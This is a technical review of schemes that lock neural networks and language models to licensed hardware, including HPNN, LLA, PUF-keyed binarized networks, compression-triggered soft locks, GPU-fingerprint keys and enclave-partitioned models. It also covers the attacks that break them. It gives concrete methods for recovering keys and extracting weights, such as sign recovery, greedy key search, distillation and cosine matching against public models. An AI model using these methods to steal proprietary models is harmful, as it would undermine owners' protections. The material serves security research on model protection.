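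| Network | Key bits | Accuracy, right key | Accuracy, wrong keys | Bits found by training alone | Queries, full attack | Seconds, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 32 | 98.1% | 27.6% | 100% | 156 | 0.18 |
| MLP | 64 | 98.1% | 10.4% | 93.8% | 252 | 0.25 |
| MLP | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 87.6% | 444 | 0.35 |
| LeNet | 32 | 99.0% | 86.7% | 100% | 1,166 | 6.48 |
| LeNet | 64 | 99.0% | 49.9% | 96.9% | 1,262 | 7.49 |
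| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 85.9% | 1,464 | 10.02 |
| ResNet | 64 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 57.8% | 17,296 | 256 |
| ResNet | 128 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 58.6% | 28,096 | 347 |
| ResNet | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 56.6% | 122,744 | 1,247 |
| Vision transformer | 64 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 56.2% | 12,864 | 954 |
| Vision transformer | 128 | 98.9% | 98.4% | 54.7% | 18,912 | 1,445 |
| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 54.6% | 95,808 | 6,705 |

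The MLP results fit the simple test exactly. The attack always used three queries per key bit plus another 60, which were probably for checking. Recovering a 128-bit key took about a third of a second.

On the two large networks, training alone recovered only about 55 to 59% of the bits, compared with 50% for guessing. The full attack spent most of its time on these networks checking and correcting. The number of queries also grew faster than the key length, more than quadrupling when the ResNet's key went from 128 to 196 bits, so the results don't show that much longer keys would be equally easy to find.

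The locks on the large networks were ineffective even without an attack. Like the ResNet, the transformer worked almost as well with random wrong keys as with the correct one, averaging at least 98%. This may also explain why training did so badly, because gradient descent gets little signal from a key bit that hardly affects the output. The table therefore shows effective locks only on small networks.

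AlexNet doesn't fill this gap. In Li's dissertation, 256 key bits in its fully connected layers lowered accuracy only from 91.7% to 91.0%. Li suspects the drop was small because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. Training alone found far more of the key bits here, 97.2%, and the full attack found the rest in 827 seconds with 15,258 queries. The position of the key bits also matters. In LeNet, 64 key bits lowered accuracy by 49.1 percentage points in the fully connected layers but by only 4.7 points in the convolutional layers.

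### Finding signs without the published weights

Cryptographers have worked on a harder version of the same problem, in which the attacker has no published weights and must reconstruct the whole network from its outputs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) builds on a 2020 attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov that also relies on critical points. When the input crosses a critical point, a single neuron switches on or off, so the change in the output's slope comes from that neuron alone and is proportional to its weights. If the slopes in two input directions change by 6 and −3, the neuron's weights for those inputs are in the ratio 2 to −1.

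The weights could be 2 and −1 or −2 and 1, since both give the same ratio. The 2020 attack could quickly find the sign in narrow layers, using a method that Canales-Martínez and colleagues call Freeze. It changes one neuron's value while holding the rest of its layer constant, as in the 2024 attack on HPNN. In wider layers, the only method was to try every combination of signs, of which there are 2²⁵⁶ for a layer of 256 neurons. An attacker on HPNN is in the same position, because the published weights reveal everything about a locked neuron except its sign.

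Canales-Martínez and colleagues found faster methods. An attacker can find all of a layer's signs together if he has enough control over the layer. He makes small random changes to the input, calculates how much each one moves every neuron's sum, and records how much the output changes. Solving a system of linear equations then gives each neuron's influence on the output. A neuron with no influence must be inactive, which reveals its sign. The method takes *d* + 1 queries for a layer of *d* neurons, while the test by Li and colleagues takes three queries per neuron.

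The "neuron wiggle" was developed for wide layers, where the attacker cannot move one neuron alone. He chooses the direction that moves the target neuron much more than the others, steps both ways along it from a critical point, and compares how much the output changes. The target neuron contributes on one side only, which is usually the side with the larger change.

Suppose the target neuron would change the output by 3 and the other neurons together would change it by 1. The output changes by 3 + 1 = 4 on the target's active side and by −1 on the other, so the attacker gets the sign right. If the other neurons contribute −2 instead, the changes are 3 − 2 = 1 and 2, and the attacker gets the sign wrong. Their contribution varies between critical points, so the attacker repeats the test at 200 points and takes the majority result. The last hidden layer needs a different method because its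 neurons affect the output by the same amounts everywhere, so repeating the test cannot correct a mistake.

The team tested these methods on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters. They found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. They assumed that the attacker already knew the weights apart from their signs, so the test was equivalent to breaking an HPNN lock with a key bit on every hidden neuron. Such a key has more than ten times as many bits as the longest one Li and colleagues recovered from the ResNet.

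This result makes it unlikely that longer keys would protect HPNN, at least in fully connected networks. The classifier was only 52.5% accurate, which is normal for a fully connected network on CIFAR-10. Canales-Martínez and colleagues argue that their methods also apply to convolutional networks, since a convolution is a special case of a fully connected layer, but they did not demonstrate them on one.

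An owner could make these attacks harder by having the device return only the name of the chosen class, without scores. An attacker then can't see small changes in the output unless the input lies on the border between two classes. Even so, *Normal Alignment* (2026) presents a method that finds all the signs from class labels alone without trying every combination. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes reconstructing whole networks from labels. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of random inputs, but the networks had four and six hidden layers of only 16 neurons each, and collecting the necessary points still took many queries. Hiding the scores is therefore an obstacle for now, although an attacker who already has the published weights has much less to find.

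Attackers with physical access can also look inside the chip. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on neural network hardware, Potluri and Koushanfar describe how to read a chip's registers through its scan chain in the middle of a calculation. They consider hardware attacks far more powerful than queries alone. A single reading of a locked neuron's value after the sign flip would reveal its key bit, because the attacker can calculate the value without the flip. The survey also points out that attacks on networks have no equivalent of AppSAT, the circuit attack that trades some accuracy for less effort.

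### Which other locks fail this way

Li and colleagues argue that their attack can be adapted to all the variants of HPNN they can foresee. The owner might replace the sign flip with another operation, change single weights or biases, or put key bits in convolutional or pooling layers. They tested the attack only on sign flips, so they support the claim about other variants by reasoning alone.

A lock might double a neuron's pre-activation value when the key bit is 1. Since max(2*z*, 0) = 2 · max(*z*, 0), this is the same as doubling the next layer's weights on that neuron's output. A wrong guess of the key bit puts the next layer's critical points in the wrong places, which the attacker can detect with queries. This works for any positive multiplier but not for every operation. For example, adding a secret constant before ReLU isn't equivalent to rescaling the next layer's weights. But it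 does move the neuron's own critical points, so the attacker can calculate where they would be with and without the constant and query the device to see where its output bends.

Within a layer, changing a neuron's weight or bias also moves only that neuron's critical points, so the attacker can work on each neuron separately. Li argues that this makes such locks weaker than HPNN. The argument is convincing if each neuron has only a few key bits. If a neuron has 64 weights with a key bit each, its critical points have 2⁶⁴ possible positions, too many to test one by one. The attacker would need the slope measurements from cryptanalytic extraction, which give the ratios between the weights. He could then compare each ratio with the few values that the key allows. This is straightforward in the first hidden layer but harder in later ones, where he cannot adjust each input to the neuron separately.

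The argument doesn't apply to locks that withhold real numbers. CoreLocker removes the largest weights, so the attacker must measure the missing values instead of choosing between two candidates. Deep-Lock encrypts every weight, so the attacker would have to reconstruct the entire network.

Smooth activation functions also limit the attack. Li and colleagues used a vision transformer with ReLU, but transformers usually use smooth functions such as GELU, which have no sharp bend and therefore no critical points. An attacker may still be able to detect a sign flip, because GELU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. The attacker could choose an input that makes a neuron's sum large and positive before the lock acts, vary that sum alone, and see whether the output changes. Checking each layer would still require another method.

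Li and colleagues concluded that key bits should go into the accelerator's arithmetic units, where each bit would affect many calculations. They later designed LLA mainly to resist oracle-guided attacks.

### Swapped columns in binarized networks

Binarized networks, whose weights and neuron outputs are all +1 or −1, suit small devices because they need little memory and no real multiplication. They can run inside grids of resistive memory cells. These cells keep their contents without power, so a thief can take the chip apart and read the weights. Storing the weights encrypted and decrypting them before each use would lose much of the benefit of calculating inside the memory.

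Rajendran's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Secure Computing Systems using Emerging Technologies*, therefore proposes locks that take their key from a PUF. The locks alter the weight matrix, in which each column holds one neuron's weights. One version inverts columns, which amounts to a sign flip for each neuron. Another swaps neighbouring columns. The example network classifies handwritten digits and has three hidden layers of 512 neurons. Each bit of a 256-bit key determines whether to swap a pair of columns, along with the neurons' normalization values. The licensed chip regenerates the key and undoes the swaps. Without the key, about half the pairs send their outputs to the wrong places, as with filter swaps.

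Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, broke the swapping version without using an unlocked device. Their attacker has read the locked weights from the chip and has 5,000 labelled images. He runs the network on his own computer and uses its accuracy to judge each guess:

1. Start with a key of 256 zeros, which means no swaps.
2. Measure the network's accuracy with the first key bit set to 0 and then to 1, and keep the better value.
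3. Do the same for each of the other bits.
4. Go through the key again if necessary, since the best value of one bit can depend on the others.

As with the scrambled feature maps, each correct bit restores a little accuracy. The locked network scored about 58% and the original 96.45%. A random key swaps about 128 pairs, so undoing one swap should gain about 0.3 percentage points on average, or 15 more correct answers out of 5,000.

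To deal with bits that depend on each other, Basak and colleagues also searched the key in blocks of four or eight bits, testing every combination within a block before moving to the next. One pass takes 512 accuracy measurements with single bits, 1,024 with four-bit blocks and 8,192 with eight-bit blocks.

| Bits tested together | Key bits recovered | Accuracy after the attack | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
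| 1 | 85.14% | 93.47% | 7.3 minutes |
| 4 | 85.63% | 93.63% | 14.5 minutes |
| 8 | 86.99% | 93.92% | 59.3 minutes |

The team tested the attack on 100 keys, but tried blocks of eight on only ten keys. Larger blocks took longer and helped very little. About 33 to 38 bits of each key were still wrong, but the network lost only about three points of accuracy. The wrong bits probably belong to pairs of neurons that have similar functions, so swapping the two neurons has little effect.

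Two features of the experiment make the attack look stronger than the evidence supports. The scheme permits a separate 256-bit key for each hidden layer, or 768 bits in total, but Basak and colleagues used the same key for all three. With separate keys, undoing a swap in one layer would restore less accuracy, because the other layers would still be out of order. They also compared their result with that of a new network trained on the same 5,000 images, which scored only 59%. Even simple networks normally classify handwritten digits with more than 90% accuracy after training on that many examples, so the attack's advantage over training a new model is probably much smaller than the gap between 59% and 93% suggests.

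Rajendran, Deb and Chattopadhyay (2025), in *Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures*, combined swaps with inversions of rows or columns. Without the key, accuracy fell to between 7.7% and 13.3%, even when they locked only one layer. The inversions need a correction to handle ties. A neuron outputs +1 if its sum is at least as large as a threshold, so reversing the signs alone would turn a tie into −1. Because the difference between the sum and the threshold is always even, adding 2 to the reversed threshold fixes the tie without changing any other result.

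The lower accuracy should make the search by Basak and colleagues harder to start, because one correct bit hardly helps when the network's accuracy is no better than chance. Basak and colleagues leave an attack on inversions to future work. Rajendran and colleagues measured only how badly the network performs without the key, and did not test any attack. They assume that the thief has the device, so he could also use it as an oracle. In a binarized network, every weight, hidden value and key bit has only two possible values, so an attacker can describe the whole network with a Boolean formula. The SAT attack therefore applies in principle, but each neuron adds up hundreds of inputs and the longest combined key has 2,712 bits, which could make the formula too hard to solve.

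## Locking large language models to hardware

Wrong HPNN keys barely affected the vision transformer in the 2024 tests, and language models tolerate even more damage. Li and colleagues locked four language models with HPNN's sign flips to compare it with their new lock, LLA, and performance dropped only slightly in most settings.

A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words). It represents each token as a list of numbers, the hidden state, which it passes through a stack of transformer blocks. Each block has an attention module, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network (FFN), which handles each token separately. The FFN multiplies the hidden state by one weight matrix to get a longer list, applies an activation function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. Most FFN neurons matter little for any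 one token. Li and colleagues cite a finding that more than 95% of them are inactive when OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model, processes text. A wrong sign can activate a neuron that should be inactive, but this adds only a little noise because the FFN sums over thousands of neurons.

A few numbers in the hidden state matter far more than the others. Some positions, called outlier features, hold much larger values than the rest. The most extreme values are called massive activations, which *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as larger than 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), a hidden state typically contains fewer than ten massive activations, and they act as fixed biases that the model needs.

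Single weights can be just as important. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed a few weights that earlier researchers had identified as the source of large activations in five models. In OLMo-7B, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 9.59 to 42,024. In five other models, they zeroed weights chosen by size alone, with no measurable effect. A lock that changes only a few weights therefore has to target the ones that produce the large activations, which are not necessarily the largest weights.

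### How LLA locks a block

LLA locks one FFN in a finished model, without retraining. The owner does the following.

1. Run sample inputs through the model and find the first block whose output contains outlier features. Outliers tend to stay in the same positions from block to block, so locking a later block would leave clues in the earlier ones.
2. Score each neuron in that block's FFN by multiplying its average output by the total size of its weights on the outlier features. The neurons with the highest scores become the protected neurons.
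3. Move the protected neurons to the front of the FFN.
4. Mix their outputs with a randomized Hadamard matrix, which spreads each neuron's effect evenly over all the protected positions.
5. Divide the mixed values into groups of 16 and choose a secret shuffle for each group.
6. Multiply the second weight matrix by the inverse of all these changes, and publish the result.

Let *X* be the FFN's input, *W*₁ and *W*₂ its two weight matrices, and σ the activation function. The matrices *P*, *R* and *K* do the reordering, mixing and shuffling. The locked FFN calculates

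*Y* = σ(*X* *W*₁*P*) *R* *K* (*K*ᵀ*R*ᵀ*P*ᵀ*W*₂).

Each of these three matrices is orthogonal, so multiplying it by its transpose (marked ᵀ) cancels it. *P* can move past σ because σ is applied to each value separately. All three matrices then cancel, leaving the original σ(*X* *W*₁)*W*₂. The owner publishes the products *W*₁*P* and *K*ᵀ*R*ᵀ*P*ᵀ*W*₂ as ordinary weight matrices and keeps only *K* secret. The licensed accelerator applies *K* by rerouting the values as they leave its arithmetic units, so that they line up with the rearranged weights again.

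Suppose four protected neurons output 8, 2, 0 and 0. The mixing matrix could be

*R* = ½ [[1, −1, 1, 1], [1, 1, 1, −1], [1, −1, −1, −1], [1, 1, −1, 1]],

which turns the outputs into 5, −3, 5 and 3. If a wrong key swaps the first two, undoing the mixing gives 0, 2, −8 and 0. The large value has moved to another neuron and changed sign. Without the mixing, an attacker would only have to put the 8 in the right place, and could ignore the zeros. Some mistakes remain mild even with it. Swapping the last two mixed values gives 8, 0, 0 and 2, which preserves the outlier.

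### The length of the key

The accelerator shuffles each group of 16 neurons with a Beneš network, a grid of switches that each pass two values straight through or swap them. A 16-lane network has seven stages of eight switches. Each switch takes one key bit, so a group needs 56 bits, or 3.5 per neuron, and 2,048 protected neurons in 128 groups need 7,168 bits. Different switch settings can produce the same shuffle, and 16 values have only 16! possible orders, about 2.1 × 10¹³, or 44.25 bits per group. The effective key length is therefore at most 5,664 bits, which still leaves far too many possibilities for an attacker to try them all.

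LLA's overhead is less than 0.1% for 7,168 key bits, and most of it comes from the mixing. Multiplying directly by a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix takes about 4.2 million multiplications per token, compared with about four billion for a model with four billion parameters. The number of multiplications for the mixing grows with the square of the number of protected neurons, so protecting 8,192 neurons this way would add about 1.6% to the same model's computation, though faster methods exist for Hadamard matrices.

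### What the tests found

The four test models came from Minitron, a family of language models with about four or eight billion parameters. They originally scored 54.6 to 65.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues protected between 256 and 8,192 neurons and averaged the results over ten random keys. LLA made all four models unusable in every configuration.

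Li and colleagues also tested which parts of the lock mattered by removing or replacing them in one of the models. Locking a different block or random neurons caused little damage. Without the mixing, some wrong keys left the model working fairly well because they kept most of the critical neurons in place by chance. But sign flips worked as well as shuffles when applied to the mixed outputs of the right neurons. HPNN's poor results on language models therefore come mainly from where it puts its sign flips.

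The shuffles were harder to attack. The strongest attack in the tests replaces each secret shuffle with an adjustable matrix, compares the model's output probabilities with those of an unlocked copy, and improves the matrix by gradient descent. It then rounds the largest entry in each column to 1 and the others to 0. This attack never recovered the positions of more than 86% of the protected neurons with 256 neurons, or 38% with 8,192. A similar attack on the sign-flip version recovered every key bit in one of the four models under several settings.

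These figures are less reassuring than Li and colleagues suggest. At 86%, about 36 of the 256 positions are wrong, and an attacker could start a further search from that result. Even 38% is well above the 6% that random guessing would give within groups of 16. Li and colleagues limited each run to two hours on one workstation graphics card and took the best of three. Their 2024 attack needed almost two hours for a small vision transformer. A thief who wants a model that cost millions of dollars to train can afford thousands of times more computing.

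LLA's designers did not run the 2024 attack's geometric steps on it. They argue that the attack would fail because the FFN's inner layer is wider than its input, which prevents an attacker from adjusting one neuron at a time, and because the mixing ties the key bits together. Both are good reasons to expect that attack to fail, but they don't rule out other attacks. No outside group appears to have published an attack on LLA. The nearest result, in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026), recovers secret permutations from a different design that relies on an enclave.

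An attacker with physical access to the accelerator might recover LLA's key quickly. He can calculate the values that enter the shuffle, because everything before it is in the published file. If he can read the FFN's output for one token from the accelerator's memory, he gets 3,072 linear equations for the smallest test model. With 2,048 protected neurons, this is normally enough to solve for the shuffled values, and comparing them with the unshuffled ones reveals the key. Li and colleagues argue that LLA resists probing because only delay registers lie between the arithmetic units and the locking module. This attack would not need to probe there, and their security analysis doesn't consider it. An accelerator could prevent it by encrypting what it writes to memory.

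### Replacing the locked block

Besides the risk of distillation, Li and colleagues acknowledge that LLA is less effective on very small models without prominent outliers.

This weakness could also affect larger models in future. Outliers make it hard to run models with low-precision numbers, so engineers have a reason to remove them. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that researchers trained without the usual outliers by changing the training algorithm.

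Distillation is a more serious threat because the locked part is so small. In the smallest test model, the FFN's two matrices hold 56.6 million weights, about 1.4% of the total. The attacker can keep the first matrix and most of the second. With 2,048 protected neurons, only the rows that the shuffle affects need retraining, and these hold 6.3 million weights. The attacker could instead train one 16-by-16 matrix for each group, a total of 32,768 numbers. The gradient attack already does something close to this but then rounds the result to a strict shuffle, which is unnecessary for an attacker if the model works without it.

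*A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests distillation attacks on models with some layers hidden in secure hardware. The attacker built a replica by replacing the hidden layers with randomly initialised layers of the same structure and training these on the full model's answers to about 51,000 prompts. When only the last layer of Llama 2 70B was hidden, the replica kept 99% of the original's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and 72% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When the first layers were hidden, the replica scored close to zero on TriviaQA.

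This finding partly supports LLA, which locked the first or second block in all four tests. Huang and colleagues also proved that errors in an early layer can ruin the final output, although their proof covers an idealised transformer with infinitely many layers. However, their attacker had to learn whole layers from random weights. Someone attacking LLA already has the original attention weights, the original first matrix and a scrambled copy of the second, and so starts much closer to the original weights. Nobody seems to have measured how many queries this attack would need.

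An attacker might not need an oracle. Massive activations barely change from one input to the next, so the attacker could delete the protected neurons, replace the missing large values with constants, and fine-tune those few constants on ordinary text. This would fail if the protected neurons also carry information that varies with the input. The attack would take little compute to try, but Li and colleagues do not report testing it.

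### Models that fail when a thief compresses them

LLA needs an accelerator with a locking module. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues look for locks that work on existing chips. Their "soft" locks exploit differences in the number formats and shortcuts that chips support. Owners of small devices often shrink a model by quantization, which stores its weights with fewer bits, or by pruning. A soft-locked model works in its authorised form but fails when someone converts it to another form.

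To make one, the owner fine-tunes the model to minimise

*L*(*f*ₐ(*x*), *y*) + λ(ε − *L*(*f*ᵤ(*x*), *y*))².

Here *L* measures the error on input *x* with correct answer *y*, *f*ₐ is the authorised model, and *f*ᵤ is the same model after the forbidden conversion. The first term keeps the authorised model accurate, and the second pushes the converted model's error towards a high target, ε. Clifford and colleagues set ε to 5, although uniform guessing among ten classes would give an error of 2.3.

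The table shows some of their results. BERT's task was to judge whether film reviews are positive.

| Model | Authorised form | Forbidden form | Authorised accuracy | Forbidden accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Unpruned | 5% pruned | 89% | 22% |
| ResNet18 | Unpruned | 25% pruned | 93% | 10% |
| BERT | Unpruned | 25% pruned | 93% | 50% |
| ResNet18 | 32-bit floating point | 8-bit floating point | 90% | 25% |
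| ResNet18 | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers | 90% | 18% |
| ResNet18 | 8-bit integers | 8-bit floating point | 47% | 41% |

The pruning locks at 25% reduced both models to chance accuracy, whereas pruning a quarter of the weights without the lock had almost no effect on either. The quantization locks also did a lot of damage when the forbidden format had fewer bits than the authorised one. The lock in the last row failed, because it halved accuracy in the authorised format and left little difference between the two formats. The method can stop a thief from compressing a model, but it hasn't tied one to a particular 8-bit chip.

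A thief can avoid the lock by running the authorised form of the model on whatever hardware he has. Clifford and colleagues found that imitating missing hardware features in software made OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, take 1.9 times as long to process a prompt. That delay is a nuisance for a phone app but tolerable for many other uses.

They also tried to remove the soft locks. Retraining restored most of the accuracy of models locked against 50% pruning after about five passes through the data, but it never fully repaired those locked at 5% or 25%. Adding random noise to the weights, which takes much less computation, worked well in some cases and hardly at all in others. A locked model's accuracy dropped mainly near the level of pruning the owner had chosen, so a thief could try another level. Locking at 5% seemed to prevent this, but it lowered authorised accuracy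 by up to ten points on some image datasets. Making a soft lock for these small models took about an hour on one graphics card.

### Keys from a graphics card's behaviour

The "hard" locks in the same paper transform all the weights with a secret that the device derives from its own behaviour, called a fingerprint. One fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a graphics card takes to add numbers repeatedly. Another comes from the rounding errors that build up in a long calculation, which differ between cards because they do the arithmetic in different orders. The third is a PUF based on the random contents of a card's memory at startup.

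Three transformations each reduced a ResNet18 classifier's accuracy from 95.4% to 10% with a wrong fingerprint and restored it fully with the right one: encrypting the weights with AES, shuffling all the weights, and a modified form of AES. With plain AES, decrypting with a wrong key gives uniformly random bytes, while real weights cluster around zero, so an attacker can reject a wrong key without running the model. The modified form addresses this by converting the weights to a uniform distribution before encryption and reversing the conversion after decryption, so that even wrongly decrypted weights look plausible.

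Testing all *b*-bit fingerprints took the following CPU time. The last column applies the formula to the clock fingerprint, which has at most 20 bits.

| Transformation | Time to try every fingerprint | With 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| AES | 0.3 × 2ᵇ seconds | 3.6 days |
| Modified AES | 1.3 × 2ᵇ seconds | 16 days |
| Shuffling | 2.7 × 2ᵇ seconds | 33 days |

With a thousand processor cores, even the slowest search would take less than an hour. Each attempt would take much longer with a large language model if the attacker had to run the whole model. But the attacker might be able to test a key without doing so, because different layers have different parameter distributions. For example, the scales in normalization layers are often close to 1, so checking a few hundred of them could reveal that a key is wrong.

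The attacker would rarely have to try a million values, because graphics cards built on the same chip design often share a clock fingerprint. The RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000, for example, both gave 4b85a. Clifford and colleagues print the values for about 20 cards, along with the program that produces them, which anyone can run on a rented card of the right type. The fingerprint can also cause problems for honest customers, because it isn't always stable. A software update changed the H100's value from 3f67c to 4787c, and the RTX 4090 is listed with two values for the same software version.

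The memory PUF is much stronger, with more than 256 bits, but it needs firmware support that current cards lack, according to their 2025 poster. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) examines 37 PUFs that need no special hardware and reports that researchers have found it hard to compare such methods fairly across many devices.

A device restores the weights of a hard-locked model when it loads the model. This took at most 2.7 seconds for the test classifier and adds no time to each query. The plain weights then stay in memory, but Clifford and colleagues assume that attackers have no access to the machine. They say that none of their locks is secure by itself. They tested the hard locks only on the image classifier, so the overhead and reliability on a large language model remain unknown.

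### Newer keys for language models

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) scrambles a language model's final hidden states with permutations, sign flips and reflections, using a fresh secret for every request. The scrambling runs in software around the model, which a thief could remove from a published file, so the method is better suited to a server the owner controls. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) locks small add-on modules with a key to protect private data in a model. Attackers without the right key picked the correct person's name from 100 candidates 1.6 to 8.5% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

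The partial lock by El Feghali and colleagues puts the key in the weights by swapping attention heads and FFN neurons between layers. The owner has to train the model from the start to work in both the original and keyed arrangements. Updating the keyed arrangement once every 20 steps adds about 5% overhead to training. For the 650-million-parameter model, the key takes up less than 13 KiB.

To test the lock, researchers trained the keyed version of a smaller model on 400 invented biographies. It recalled all of them, and the public version recalled none. An attacker then fine-tuned the public version on half the biographies, but after 100 passes it still recalled none of the other half. Password-locked models had failed a similar test. When the attacker had random parts of the key, accuracy stayed near zero until those parts made up more than 90% of it.

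That sharp threshold would block the gradual searches that worked against scrambled feature maps and swapped columns, but only if the attacker judges guesses by accuracy. The probability the model gives to the right answer could start to rise before accuracy does, and half the biographies would be enough to measure it. El Feghali and colleagues did not try to search for the permutation this way, but they found that weight sizes partly reveal which units the key moves, which would narrow such a search.

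## Shuffled weights that a secure enclave puts right

LLA needs a purpose-built accelerator to undo its shuffles. Many devices already have a fast graphics processor (GPU), which their owner can inspect freely, and a main processor with an enclave, which is private but slow. Several locks published since 2022 divide a model between the GPU and the enclave. The GPU stores the locked weights and does the large matrix multiplications, while the enclave holds the key and corrects the results. Putting the whole model in the enclave would be simpler but much slower. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports a slowdown of up to 50 times, and *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports 112 times for language models.

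Dividing the work makes sense only if the enclave's correction takes much less computation than the GPU's multiplication. For a layer with *n* inputs and *n* outputs, the GPU does about *n*² multiplications for each token, while the enclave needs only about *n* steps to reorder, rescale or subtract values. In BERT, where *n* is 768, that is less than 1% of the arithmetic. Most of the weaknesses researchers later found come from limiting the enclave to so little computation.

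### ShadowNet and TransLinkGuard

Sun and colleagues published ShadowNet in 2023, after their survey of unprotected models in Android apps. ShadowNet locks convolutional networks by reordering the filters in each layer and multiplying each filter by a secret number. A secure enclave undoes both changes and also runs the activation functions.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with weights (2, −1) and (1, 3), and both inputs are 1, so the correct outputs are 1 and 4. The owner swaps the neurons, multiplies the weights of the new first neuron by 0.5 and those of the second by 3, and gives the GPU the results, (0.5, 1.5) and (6, −3). When the model runs, the enclave adds secret noise, say (5, 2), to the inputs and sends the GPU (6, 3). The GPU returns 7.5 and 27. The enclave subtracts the noise's contribution, 5.5 and 24, which leaves 2 and 3. It then divides these by 0.5 and 3 to get 4 and 1,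 and swaps them to get the correct outputs, 1 and 4.

The noise prevents the device's owner from recording a layer's true inputs and outputs and using them to solve for its weights. NNSplitter appears vulnerable to this attack.

TransLinkGuard, from 2024, locks transformers with permutations alone and uses the enclave once per layer. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, by Saini, Jiang and Liu, describes the steps for a layer of Llama, Meta's language model. Let *x* be the hidden state entering the layer, and let π and ρ be secret permutations. The GPU holds the shuffled hidden state, *x*π, and four kinds of locked weights: πᵀ*W*ₐ and *W*ₒπ for the input and output of the attention module, and πᵀ*W*₁ and ρᵀ*W*₂ for the feed-forward network.

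| Step | Where | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Enter attention | GPU | (*x*π)(πᵀ*W*ₐ) = *xW*ₐ |
| Leave attention with result *s* | GPU | *s*(*W*ₒπ) = (*sW*ₒ)π; adding *x*π gives a new hidden state, *h*π |
| Enter the feed-forward network | GPU | (*h*π)(πᵀ*W*₁) = *hW*₁; the activation function turns this into *a* |
| Add noise *m* and shuffle | Enclave | (*a* + *m*)ρ |
| Leave the feed-forward network | GPU | (*a* + *m*)ρρᵀ*W*₂ = *aW*₂ + *mW*₂ |
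| Remove the noise | Enclave | Subtract *mW*₂ and put the result in the next layer's order |

The permutations cancel in the first three steps without the enclave's help. The lock takes effect at *W*₂, whose rows are in the order ρ while *a* is in its normal order. Only the enclave holds ρ, and the noise hides how the enclave has rearranged *a*.

### Weights that still point the same way

Most companies build their language model by fine-tuning a public one on their own data, which changes the weights only a little. An attacker can download the same public model and compare its weights with the shuffled ones.

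The weights of one neuron form a vector, which has a length and a direction. Multiplying the vector by a positive number changes its length but not its direction, and moving it to another position in the matrix changes neither. Cosine similarity compares directions:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|).

It is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

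A public layer might have the weight vectors (3, 4), (4, −3) and (−5, 1). The owner's fine-tuning changes them to (3.2, 3.9), (3.9, −3.2) and (−4.9, 1.2). The lock then shuffles these vectors and multiplies them by secret numbers. The attacker calculates the similarity between each locked vector and each public one.

| Locked vector | Public (3, 4) | Public (4, −3) | Public (−5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
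| (−9.8, 2.4) | −0.392 | −0.920 | 0.999 |
| (1.6, 1.95) | 0.999 | 0.044 | −0.470 |
| (11.7, −9.6) | −0.044 | 0.999 | −0.882 |

Each row has one value close to 1, which shows where the vector belongs. The attacker can then estimate the secret multiplier from the vectors' lengths. The first locked vector is about 10.09 long and its public counterpart is 5.10 long, so the attacker multiplies the locked vector by their ratio, 0.505. The result is (−4.95, 1.21), close to the owner's true weights of (−4.9, 1.2).

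Matching is even easier in a real model, because unrelated vectors with hundreds of entries are nearly always close to perpendicular. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, on three fine-tuned models. The distance between a private vector and its public original averaged 0.0006, while the next closest public vector was 0.80 away.

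The 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues had already shown how much public models help an attacker. It tested five ways of dividing a model between an enclave and a GPU. Four kept part of the model in the enclave, such as the last layer, the first four layers or the largest 1% of the weights. The fifth was ShadowNet. The attacker combined the exposed weights with a public model and trained the result on answers from the victim model, using a number of queries less than 1% of the training set's size. The resulting copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as those made by an attacker who could not see any private weights. With no protection, they were 4.24 times as accurate, so the five defences reduced the copies' accuracy by only about a tenth.

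Zhang and colleagues attribute this to dividing the model after training, when private information has already spread through all the weights. Their alternative, TEESlice, puts an unmodified public model on the GPU and trains small private additions that stay in the enclave, so an attacker who copies the exposed weights gets only the public model. They report that this protects the model as well as keeping all of it in the enclave, with no loss of accuracy and less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier partitions. However, the owner has to train the model this way from the start, so TEESlice cannot lock a finished model.

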